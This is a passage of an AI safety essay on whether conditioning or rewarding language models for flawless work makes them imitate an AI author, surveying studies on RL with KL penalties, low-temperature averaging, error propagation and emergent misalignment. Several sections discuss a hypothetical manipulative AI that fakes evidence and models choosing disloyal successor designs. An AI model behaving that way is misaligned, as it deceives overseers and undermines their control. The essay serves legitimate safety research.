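The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

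$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, and that divergence is smallest when the two are identical.

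If a flawless report receives a reward of 1 and any other report receives 0, training ideally multiplies the odds of each flawless report against each flawed one by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor has the same role as $w$, so the same table applies to descriptions, checkers and rewards.

| $w$ | Reward setting with the same effect | Reports that are flawless | AI imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reward | 13% | 25% |
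| 2.7 | $\beta = 1$ | 29% | 38% |
| 10 | $\beta = 0.43$ | 60% | 63% |
| 148 | $\beta = 0.2$ | 96% | 91% |
| No limit | $\beta$ close to 0 | 100% | 94% |

The last row is the same as keeping only flawless samples. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal model for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the original model with every failing output removed.

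### Does real training behave like Bayesian updating?

Korbak's thesis distinguishes this mathematical result, which describes the best possible model, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave like a predictor conditioned on some evidence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if the stronger claim is true, a reward doesn't determine which condition a model learns. Training for helpfulness might produce a model that imitates "a very helpful AI" or one that imitates an AI pretending to be helpful. A reward for flawless reports would be ambiguous in the same way.

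The result depends on the penalty. Without it, a model would score equally well whether it wrote only flawless imitations of people, wrote only flawless imitations of an AI, or repeated a single flawless report forever. The 94% in the example comes from the penalty, which keeps the model close to the original, not from the reward.

Even with the penalty, training can end far from the ideal. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model's last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't directly copy the first. After training with a weak penalty, the model wrote 0, 0, 0 at least 97% of the time. Removing the failing sequences from the original model's output would have kept all nine passing ones. Real language models are much more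 flexible, but Dymetman argues that they have a similar problem, because repeating one good answer is much easier than keeping every good answer in its original proportion.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a basic training method can fail even without this limitation. They construct a case in which the original model would find a best answer in about six tries on average. During training, the probability of that answer falls almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes an enormous number of steps. The penalty doesn't prevent this, but selection avoids it because every sample comes from the original model. The theorem shows that such a collapse is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

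Huang and colleagues' remedy is to measure drift from a reference model that is periodically updated to the latest version. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds again, so five rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same effect as one with $\beta = 0.2$. A penalty that looks strong in each round can therefore allow a large total shift towards AI imitation.

Measurements on language models also show that the penalty gives only partial protection. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that strengthening the penalty sharply reduced the divergence it penalises, but the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly. That second divergence is large when a model stops producing text that the original would have written. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to narrow, so the penalty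 can oppose that pressure but not remove it.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the invented example. They trained small models from scratch on a mixture of sources, including collections of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. Then they rewarded the models for correct answers and tracked which format the models used.

Before it was rewarded for correctness, one model wrote 28% of its solutions in the format of a collection called TinyGSM and 62% in the format of another, OpenMathInstruct1. Once the rewards began, it soon switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, which had been more accurate. So rewarding correctness changed which source the model imitated, although nobody had rewarded the format.

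But the model didn't always come to favour the more accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data, the model started with a similar mix of formats but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's almost exclusively, even though TinyGSM's had again been more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy also suffered. A different model, trained with a penalty ten times as strong, kept some solutions in a less favoured format and finished about as accurate.

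Language models wrote the solutions in all these collections, so the experiment doesn't show a shift from human to AI authors. A format is also much cruder than an inferred author. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect that rewarding flawless reports would usually favour whichever kind of author produced most of them at first, and that the final share could differ a lot from the 94% that Bayesian updating predicts.

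### Removing mistakes without an AI author

All these calculations assume that a flawless report comes from a sample in which the imitated author happened to make no mistakes. A predictor can also produce clean text by averaging out the mistakes of many people.

A language model can make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates if its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors likely tokens, is low. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with the probability it assigned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely token. Suppose people get each step of a 20-step calculation right 90% of the time and scatter their mistakes over many wrong answers. A model that perfectly imitates one person at a time finishes without a mistake only 12% of the time. But the right answer is the most likely one at every step, so a model at a temperature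 near zero almost always gets all 20 right, even if people wrote all of its training data.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect in chess. The researchers took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate models on those by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model saw only the moves and the result, written as text, and learned to predict the next character. To rate the models, the researchers had them play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

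| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on 1500 |

A chess model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played about as well as a player rated 1500. A few of the players may have cheated by using chess programs, but anyone who did so regularly would soon have risen above 1000.

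Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with the model avoiding occasional blunders. At the lower temperature, it also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move more often (29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%).

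### When does the averaging work?

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model needs a low temperature to beat the best of the experts it learned from, in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question and the model learns the data perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it beats them all if, and only if, always choosing the most popular answer would. They prove that this happens when a single expert makes random mistakes, and when several experts each know one subject and guess at the others.

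In real chess, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the model can't tally the moves players made there and has to generalise from similar positions.

The errors also have to differ from person to person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model didn't improve: a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips. In positions common enough to compare, the players in the third group chose less varied moves. The explanation is reasonable, but three groups are too few to establish it firmly.

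Later work supports the general idea. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts wrote paragraphs about a fictional world, and each got only some of the facts right. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

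Abreu and colleagues caution that people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote doesn't remove. If most people misspell a word the same way, a low temperature makes the misspelling more likely. The same is true of substantive errors. Published theorems with missing assumptions suggest that most mathematicians might leave out an obvious assumption, and a model that followed the majority would leave it out too.

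They describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn each subject mainly from people who understand it, even without a low temperature. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knew all of. In both cases, its output could be more accurate than any one person's work, even though people wrote all the training data.

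Flawless output therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is imitating an AI. This matters most for tasks that people can already do, where only the lack of errors is superhuman. Zhang and colleagues stress that their models removed errors and did not find solutions beyond human experts, so a new proof beyond those experts' ability would need a different explanation.

### Low temperature when AI text is in the mix

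The chess models had essentially no AI players to imitate, but current predictors were trained on a great deal of AI text. For them, a low temperature could favour AI text even when people are the likelier authors. Suppose a predictor gives a 75% chance that a person wrote a report and a 25% chance that an AI did. If people would start the next sentence in ten equally likely ways, each of those openings has a probability of 7.5%. If an AI would use an eleventh opening 80% of the time, that opening has a probability of 20%, so the predictor chooses it at a low temperature. This is less of a problem in a calculation, where careful people and a good AI would write the same number.

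Length could cause another problem. A predictor may treat the pages it has already written as evidence about their author, just as Ortega and colleagues' model treated its own choice of box as the expert's. After twenty error-free pages, a predictor that began by averaging many people might infer an AI author. Researchers could test this by having a predictor write a long report at a low temperature and measuring the inferred author after the first and twentieth pages.

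## Do models match the quality of the author they infer?

After twenty error-free pages, a predictor might infer an AI author, but this inference changes its writing only if it matches the quality of its work to that author's. Karvonen's chess model seems to have done this when random opening moves made it play worse. An early code model also wrote worse code after seeing bad code. Current models still copy particular faults from their context, but there is less evidence that they lower their general standard, and hardly any of that evidence concerns flawless contexts.

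### Codex and the buggy examples

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained to predict Python code from public projects on GitHub. Because Codex was not trained as an assistant, they expected it to continue a file in keeping with the existing code, and to "complete confused code with confused code" even when it could do better.

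They tested this on 158 short programming problems, each with automatic tests for checking solutions. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution containing a subtle bug. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems with three correct worked examples, three buggy ones, or none. The examples came from the set of 30 and never included the problem being tested. Some prompts also included the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

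Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap, which grew with model size. Chen and colleagues show the gap in a graph but don't state how large it was. Codex also did worse with no examples than after correct ones, so it could write better code than it did by default.

Chen and colleagues argue that the buggy examples did not confuse the model simply by being unusual. They point out that GitHub contains plenty of poor code and that they chose common bugs, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. Most of the buggy programs ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The effect of model size is also evidence against confusion, since larger models usually handle odd input better.

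Copying doesn't explain the result well either. The examples solved unrelated problems and each had its own bug, so they had little in common except that they were wrong. The most natural explanation is that Codex inferred a careless programmer and wrote as one. However, Codex was small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, and close to a pure predictor.

### When bad code is simply hard to continue

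Later tests produced much larger drops, but they are weaker evidence that models match an author. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct solutions and reversed one operator in each, for example changing a plus to a minus. They cut each program off after the change and had four code models finish it. The completed programs passed the tests 0.5–3.1% of the time, compared with 41.1–54.9% when the models continued the correct code. On a second set of problems, built from programmers' rejected contest entries, the rates fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

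In this test, the finished program included the faulty line, so a model could pass only by working around it. In 90% of the failures researchers examined from one model, it had not reacted to the bug. It wrote much the same continuation as before, which would have been fine after the correct line. The models mostly failed because they did not adjust for the existing bug, whereas a model imitating a careless programmer would have added mistakes of its own.

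Memorization may also explain some results. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on pieces of real software where programmers had once made mistakes. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of this code correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44.44% were identical to the original programmer's. The models may have seen the old faulty versions in training, or the same difficulty may have led both the programmers and the models to make the same mistakes.

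### Errors with nothing to copy

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task so simple that a wrong answer offers nothing useful to imitate. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

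The more wrong answers a model's own history contained, the more mistakes the model made. This was true even of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, very large models that were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the whole history was correct. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift in character, in this case towards "a personality that makes errors". Codex behaved similarly, although in this study the earlier errors appeared to be the model's own.

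The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more toward solving the task than toward continuing the context. Or the models may have worked out each new total independently, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason. If the second explanation is right, reasoning models might still match a bad context when the task requires them to use it.

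*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models recover better from errors. Errors planted in the middle of a model's reasoning hurt every model tested except R1, the only reasoning model singled out in the results.

Factual mistakes can also lead to more mistakes even if the model infers nothing about the author. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more reliable, with about 50% of its claims after an unsupported one also unsupported, compared with about 80% for the smallest model. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the model has stated a false premise, its later claims build on it. Even a careful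 writer who has given a scientist the wrong birthplace may go on to invent a school there.

### Errors that offer a pattern

Reasoning doesn't fully protect models when the context contains a faulty solution to the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong drafts, told them to check each draft, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points. Stronger models lost less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's results on four sets of problems ranged from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4 points.

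To see what the models took from the drafts, the researchers used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count the edits separating two solutions. The models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong drafts than the answers they gave without a draft, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. That label gave the models reason to distrust the draft's author, so an inference about competence doesn't explain the resemblance well. The models seem to have used the draft as a starting point and been unable to discard it fully.

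Coding agents, language models that can explore a project, edit its files and run programs, show the same tendency on a more practical task. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, which either included a safety check, such as one that stops a program from reading outside its own memory, or left it out. The task was otherwise identical. Across five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure.

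The agents were usually capable of better work. When asked to review their own insecure code, they identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, in 76.5% of cases they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project. Explanations given afterwards aren't always accurate, but this one is consistent with the experiment.

A second experiment helps to separate copying from a general drop in standards. Three agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held up to five finished ones, which they didn't need for the task. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct, secure new ones by 3.4 points on average, and secure existing applications raised it by 4.4 points. But weaknesses of kinds that could not occur in the new application made little difference. The agents mainly copied the particular weaknesses they saw, whereas an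 agent that had inferred a careless programmer should have become careless about other things too.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling GLM 5.3 to follow the existing style doubled the harm from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 points to 9.0. Compared with that instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit of secure ones, so it seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code of either kind. Compared with no instruction, the warning removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sensible new colleague would also follow a project's conventions, since another part of the program may already do a check that seems to be missing.

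### Messy code and misspelt prompts

If models matched the general competence of the work around them, messy code should affect their output even when it contains no particular fault to copy. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made clean and messy versions of six software projects. Both versions of each project did the same thing, but the messy one had problems such as duplicated logic, dead code and overlong functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on both in 660 trials, though on clean code it used 7–8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for a company that sells tools for finding messy code, so they had no commercial reason to want this result. Their tests measured only whether the finished program worked, so they could have missed a decline in style.

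Misspelt prompts test the effect of surface errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, added typos to questions and also rewrote them with software that imitates learners of English. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% with clean questions and 95.5% with light typos. Imitated learner English lowered scores much more, to between 71.7% and 87.4% depending on the first language imitated.

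That drop is poor evidence that the model matched a weak writer. People checked a sample of the rewritten prompts and found that only 60% to 73% kept both the meaning and the key information, so the model was sometimes answering a damaged question. GPT-5.2 still answered most questions correctly with the most severe typos, even though these spoiled more than a third of the sampled prompts.

The table compares these results.

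| Flaw in the context | Task and model | Score without the flaw | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety checks in similar code (Sun and colleagues) | C and C++ code, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.0% | 42.0% |
| One wrong draft (Cheng and colleagues) | 13 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| One wrong draft (Cheng and colleagues) | The same 13 problems, GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Severe typos (Liu and colleagues) | School mathematics, GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 91.0% |
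| Messy but working code (Trivedi and Schmitt) | Changes to software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.3% | 92.1% |

The biggest drops came from flaws that a model could copy into its answer. Typos and untidy code, which suggest a less competent author but give the model no wrong answer to copy, caused much smaller drops. A chat format may also weaken the effect of typos, because a post-trained model has learned that the user and the Assistant are different writers. The user's spelling is then weak evidence of how well the Assistant does arithmetic.

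None of these experiments isolates a claim of expertise, such as "you are a world-class engineer". Such a claim can change the kind of document a model writes without giving it any new ability, as Hubinger and colleagues' "ARC Technical Report" title illustrates. As a more reliable cue, Chen and colleagues suggested labeling training code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label, but they didn't test this. Korbak's conditional training uses the same idea.

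### Unexplained mistakes and requested ones

Training on bad work can change a model's character as well as its competence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which Betley's team trained models to write insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

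Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The team's explanation was that a requested flaw doesn't require a malicious author, which the persona selection model would also predict.

Invented numbers show why it matters so much whether the user asked for insecure code. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a well-meaning Assistant writes insecure code unasked 2% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. One unrequested example raises the probability of malice to 29%, and a second independent one raises it to 94%. If the user asks for insecure code and both kinds of Assistant nearly always comply, the probability stays at about 1%.

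The same reasoning applies to mistakes. A false step in a proof suggests a helpful author if a teacher requested an error for pupils to find, but a careless or dishonest one if the proof is in a finished report.

Openly requesting insecure code doesn't remove the whole effect, however. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested insecure code. The models behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled the training prompts. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

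Developers can use the same idea deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that makes the bad output expected, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with confident wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that said the model gave wrong answers to trivia but was truthful and helpful about everything else. With that instruction present, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions after training on its own wrong answers, and about 22% after training on another model's. The instruction may have already accounted for the model's own answers, so training on them changed the model less.

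Other results are harder to explain as an inference about the author. In one experiment, the training instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and the unwanted character was Hitler. After training, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led some models to play Hitler at substantial rates. A model reasoning about what that instruction meant should have avoided the character, so these models were probably responding partly to the words the two instructions share.

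### Does flawless work call up an AI author?

Good contexts seem to improve a model's work. Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after none, secure neighbours made agents' applications more secure, and correct drafts generally helped Cheng and colleagues' models. But a model can improve without imitating an AI author. Chen and colleagues collected Codex's training code in May 2020, when AI had written almost none of the code on GitHub, so Codex could improve only by imitating better human programmers or by more reliably applying what it had learned from humans.

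The effect of bad contexts is also a poor guide to the size of any effect from good ones. An agent can repeat a specific flaw, such as a missing safety check, but an absence of mistakes gives it nothing specific to copy. The absence can also be much weaker evidence about the author than a mistake would be, as the earlier example of typos in letters showed.

AI-written context doesn't automatically lead to better work either. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) split programming tasks into two steps, with the second building on code from the first. Building on an agent's code lowered the success rate more often than building on a person's, with gaps of up to 13.1%. This probably reflects how easy the code was to extend, so it doesn't show which author the agent in the second step inferred.

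A control group in Dubiński and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the safety argument. They trained seven GPT-4.1 models on secure code, and all showed almost no misalignment, whether or not the questions resembled the training prompts. If good work by itself led a model to imitate a sinister AI, some misalignment might have appeared here. The test is limited because secure code isn't necessarily flawless, and a model imitating a deceptive AI might have answered the questions well.

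So the evidence moderately supports the claim that a clean context improves a model's work, but gives very little support to the claim that it does so by making the model imitate an AI. To test the second claim, researchers could adapt Sun and colleagues' design to use equally secure neighbouring applications, some written by people and some by AI. They could check whether the agent's code took on features typical of AI, then remove the last few mistakes from the human-written applications and see whether those features became more common in the agent's code.

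## Does accepting human-level errors keep a request within human reach?

Accepting human-level errors in a draft removes one reason for a predictor to infer an AI author. It doesn't keep the request within human reach if no person could have written the content, or if AI already writes most documents of that kind. The most practical version of the safeguard is to accept mistakes in the draft and have people correct them.

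### Four ways to ask for a 30-page report

Suppose an engineer wants a 30-page technical report from a predictor. As in the earlier example, 75% of samples after a plain request imitate people, and 1% of those are flawless. The other 25% imitate an AI, and half of those are flawless. ("Flawless" again means free of substantive errors.)

The simplest option is to ask for an ordinary draft and not mention errors. The predictor then imitates whoever usually writes such reports. This takes no extra effort, but 99% of the imitations of human authors will contain at least one substantive error. If AI writes a large share of such reports, this option doesn't prevent the predictor from imitating an AI, because nothing in the request indicates a human author.

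The engineer could instead ask for visible mistakes. Natural mistakes are some evidence of a human author. In the example, a draft with at least one substantive error has a 14% chance of imitating an AI, down from 25%. A request for mistakes is weaker evidence, because hardly anyone asks an engineer to put errors in a report. Such requests are more likely to come from teachers who need exercises or people who want to disguise AI text. The predictor may therefore infer an author who plants errors on purpose, possibly an AI posing as a human. Someone would also have to find and remove the planted errors, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers found fewer than three of nine.

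A third option is to present the report as edited and reviewed by named colleagues, which gives the predictor a human explanation for good work. Suppose 10% of human reports and 2% of AI reports carry such a note, and 10% of the human reports that carry it are flawless. The note then lowers the share of drafts that imitate AI reports from 25% to about 6%. If the engineer then discards every flawed draft, the share rises to 25%, compared with 94% when flawed drafts are discarded after a plain request.

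The note is false, however, so the engineer has to delete it before anyone else reads the report. It also stops working if the predictor has learned that people often invent such notes. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post about using predictors for safety research, considers a more ambitious version, in which named researchers approve a paper with high confidence. Their approval makes honest mistakes less likely, but a manipulative AI could have arranged it. The post also advises against unnecessary detail, because every detail makes the described situation less probable. For example, it is routine for two colleagues to review an engineering report, but praise from five famous professors makes an unusual explanation more likely.

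The fourth option is to correct an ordinary draft. The corrections come after the predictor has finished, so they can't affect which author it infers. If the checkers find every error, the final report is flawless, and the share of AI imitations is still 25%.

The main drawback of accepting human-level errors is that the draft then needs careful checking. If it contains ten substantive errors and a checker has a 90% chance of catching each, the chance that none remain is 35%. A second, independent checker raises that to 90%, though real checkers tend to miss the same difficult errors. Asking the predictor for a corrected version would defeat the purpose, since that is another request for flawless text. A tool could instead list suspected errors and let people decide what to change. Even good checkers may overlook misleading emphasis, which matters if the draft did imitate a manipulative author.

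| Method | AI imitations among drafts | AI imitations among flawless final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, discarding flawed drafts | 25% | 94% |
| Visible mistakes | 14% at best | No flawless reports |
| Review by named people, discarding flawed drafts | 6% | 25% |
| Ordinary request, then correction | 25% | 25% |
| Review by named people, then correction | 6% | 6% |

The last two rows assume that the checkers find everything.

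### Asking for less

One remedy Hubinger and colleagues propose is to "ask for less". On this view, it is unsafe to ask a pre-trained model for anything better than a person would probably produce. They expect developers to need different methods for anything beyond the best humans can do, however careful the conditioning.

Hubinger and colleagues also advise users never to ask for more than the model can do, because such a request makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. To find the limit, users could list conditions from the most probable to the least, measure the results of each, and stop when the results stop improving. For example, the engineer might count an average of 12 substantive errors after a plain request, 8 after a request for a careful report, 6 after the note about colleagues' reviews, and still 6 after a demand for no errors at all, so the final demand would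 add risk without reducing errors. They accept that asking for too much often brings out a model's best work, but a more modest request would have produced the same work more safely.

Accepting human-level errors helps only when people could do the work in the time available and flawlessness is the only part of the request beyond them. Tolerating typos does nothing if the content itself is out of reach, since a misspelt proof may still be one that nobody could have found. Similarly, a 30-page analysis of a bridge collapse, dated the morning after, suggests an AI author however many slips it contains.

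### The floor on the chance of an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues also consider conditioning on a world where powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or where a nuclear war has set back civilisation but spared some safety researchers. They warn that no such condition can reduce the probability of an AI author below some minimum. The predictor may give some probability to a superintelligent AI already existing in secret, and no observation could lower that probability if the AI could fake any observation.

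The arithmetic is in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Let $m$ be the probability that the predictor gives to a manipulative AI already existing, and let $x$ be the probability that a condition would come about without one. If the AI would always bring the condition about, then

$$P(\text{manipulative AI} \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,x}.$$

Since $x$ is at most 1, the result can't be lower than $m$. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, a condition that is certain to be met leaves the probability at 0.01%. A condition with a probability of 1 in 100 raises it to 1%, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises it to 50%.

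About 13% of the samples in the report example are flawless, so insisting on a flawless one raises the probability of a manipulative AI from 0.01% to about 0.075%. Accepting errors avoids that rise but can't lower the probability below 0.01%. Both figures are tiny compared with the rise in the probability of any AI imitation, from 25% to 94%, and nearly all of those imitations involve ordinary AI systems.

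The floor doesn't apply to ordinary systems such as commercial chatbots, because they don't fake evidence of their absence. Dating a report 2015 almost rules out a chatbot as its author. For a manipulative AI, the floor depends on the predictor's probabilities, which its users may not know. Hubinger and colleagues note that mere uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could make $m$ quite high.

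The post derives from the same formula the rule that users should never rely on a condition whose probability is lower than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. With odds of 1 to 10,000 for the AI and 9 to 1 for the other plan, the limit is 9 in 10,000. Below that, a single request carries more risk than the other plan has of failing. For a technical report, the other plan is to have an engineer write it, so there is rarely a good reason to go near the limit.

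### Splitting the work into short pieces

Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting research into parts that separate runs of the model can handle in parallel. Each run then predicts only a short period, which leaves less time for a dangerous AI to appear in the predicted world.

A lack of errors is also weaker evidence in a short piece. If errors on different pages are independent, a person with a 1% chance of writing 30 flawless pages has an 86% chance of writing one flawless page. The AI has a 50% chance of writing 30 flawless pages, so its chance for one page is 98%. An engineer who requests each page separately and keeps only the flawless ones raises the share of AI imitations from 25% to 28%.

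This benefit disappears if the engineer puts the finished pages back into the prompt. After 10 flawless pages, the probability of an AI author is 55%. It reaches 82% after 20 pages and 94% after 30, the same as if the engineer had demanded a flawless report from the start. Correcting each page before feeding it back has the same effect, so the engineer should make corrections only after the whole draft is finished. Each prompt should contain only a human-written outline.

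Research has the same problem on a larger scale. A year's worth of results is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the situation becomes less probable each time users feed predicted research into the next run. Training a model on the combined results adds another risk, because it gives the model direct evidence that AI wrote them. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* also describes how hard it is to introduce future research into an earlier setting without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation.

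Splitting a request helps most when every part is improbable. Suppose $m$ is 1% and a plan has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of succeeding without an AI's interference. By the formula above, requesting both steps together has a 50% chance of avoiding a manipulative AI, while requesting them separately has an 82% chance of avoiding one both times. If one of the steps has a 90% chance instead, the chance of avoiding a manipulative AI is about 90% whether or not the request is split. Most pages of a technical report are easy to write, so splitting it does little to reduce this danger.

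Generating the report one page at a time could increase the danger, because every extra run is another chance to imitate a manipulative AI. With $m$ back at 1 in 10,000, each flawless page has about a 0.011% chance of imitating one. Over 30 independent pages, the chance of at least one such imitation is 0.34%, compared with 0.075% for a single flawless report. The extra runs add no risk if the predictor already has enough information to determine whether such an AI exists and only its users are unsure, since every run then reflects the same answer. One manipulative page might also do less harm than a whole report, though Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading any such output is fatal.

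Pages written separately may also use different symbols or contradict one another's figures. Somebody then has to make them consistent, which can introduce new substantive errors.

### Is an AI author a misaligned one?

An inferred AI author will usually resemble a commercial chatbot. In the report example, 25% of drafts imitate an AI even after a plain request, so discarding flawed drafts multiplies the risk from ordinary AI authors by less than four. If one such AI in 1,000 is misaligned, the chance that a draft imitates a misaligned AI rises from 0.025% to 0.094%. It would rise more if flawless work were evidence of an unusually capable AI and capable AIs were more often misaligned.

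In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's idea of an AI depends on its training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and told each one that it was an AI assistant. They then gave it questions that each described a high-stakes situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

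| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. All the models then received the same post-training and a prompt asking for good behaviour. The model trained with examples of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

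Random guessing would have produced misaligned choices half the time, so a rate of 45% is weak evidence that web text makes AI characters malign by default. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, which is better evidence that some web text does harm. The clearest result is that examples of good behaviour help a great deal, even on questions they don't cover. So an inferred AI author can be more or less dangerous depending on the training data. But the questions tested only choices between two actions, and a model that chooses well might still write a misleading report.

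Marks and colleagues favour adding such examples, and Anthropic has trained models on them in a separate stage after pre-training. They also point out that people are poor models for some traits an AI should have, such as comfort with being switched off or modified. For those traits, a well-designed AI character could be safer to imitate than a human one.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that users could also add a condition that developers in the predicted world build AI by some relatively safe method, in case the predictor still infers an AI author. They regarded this as a backstop because users would need a good idea of which methods are safe.

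### Assistants that already write as AIs

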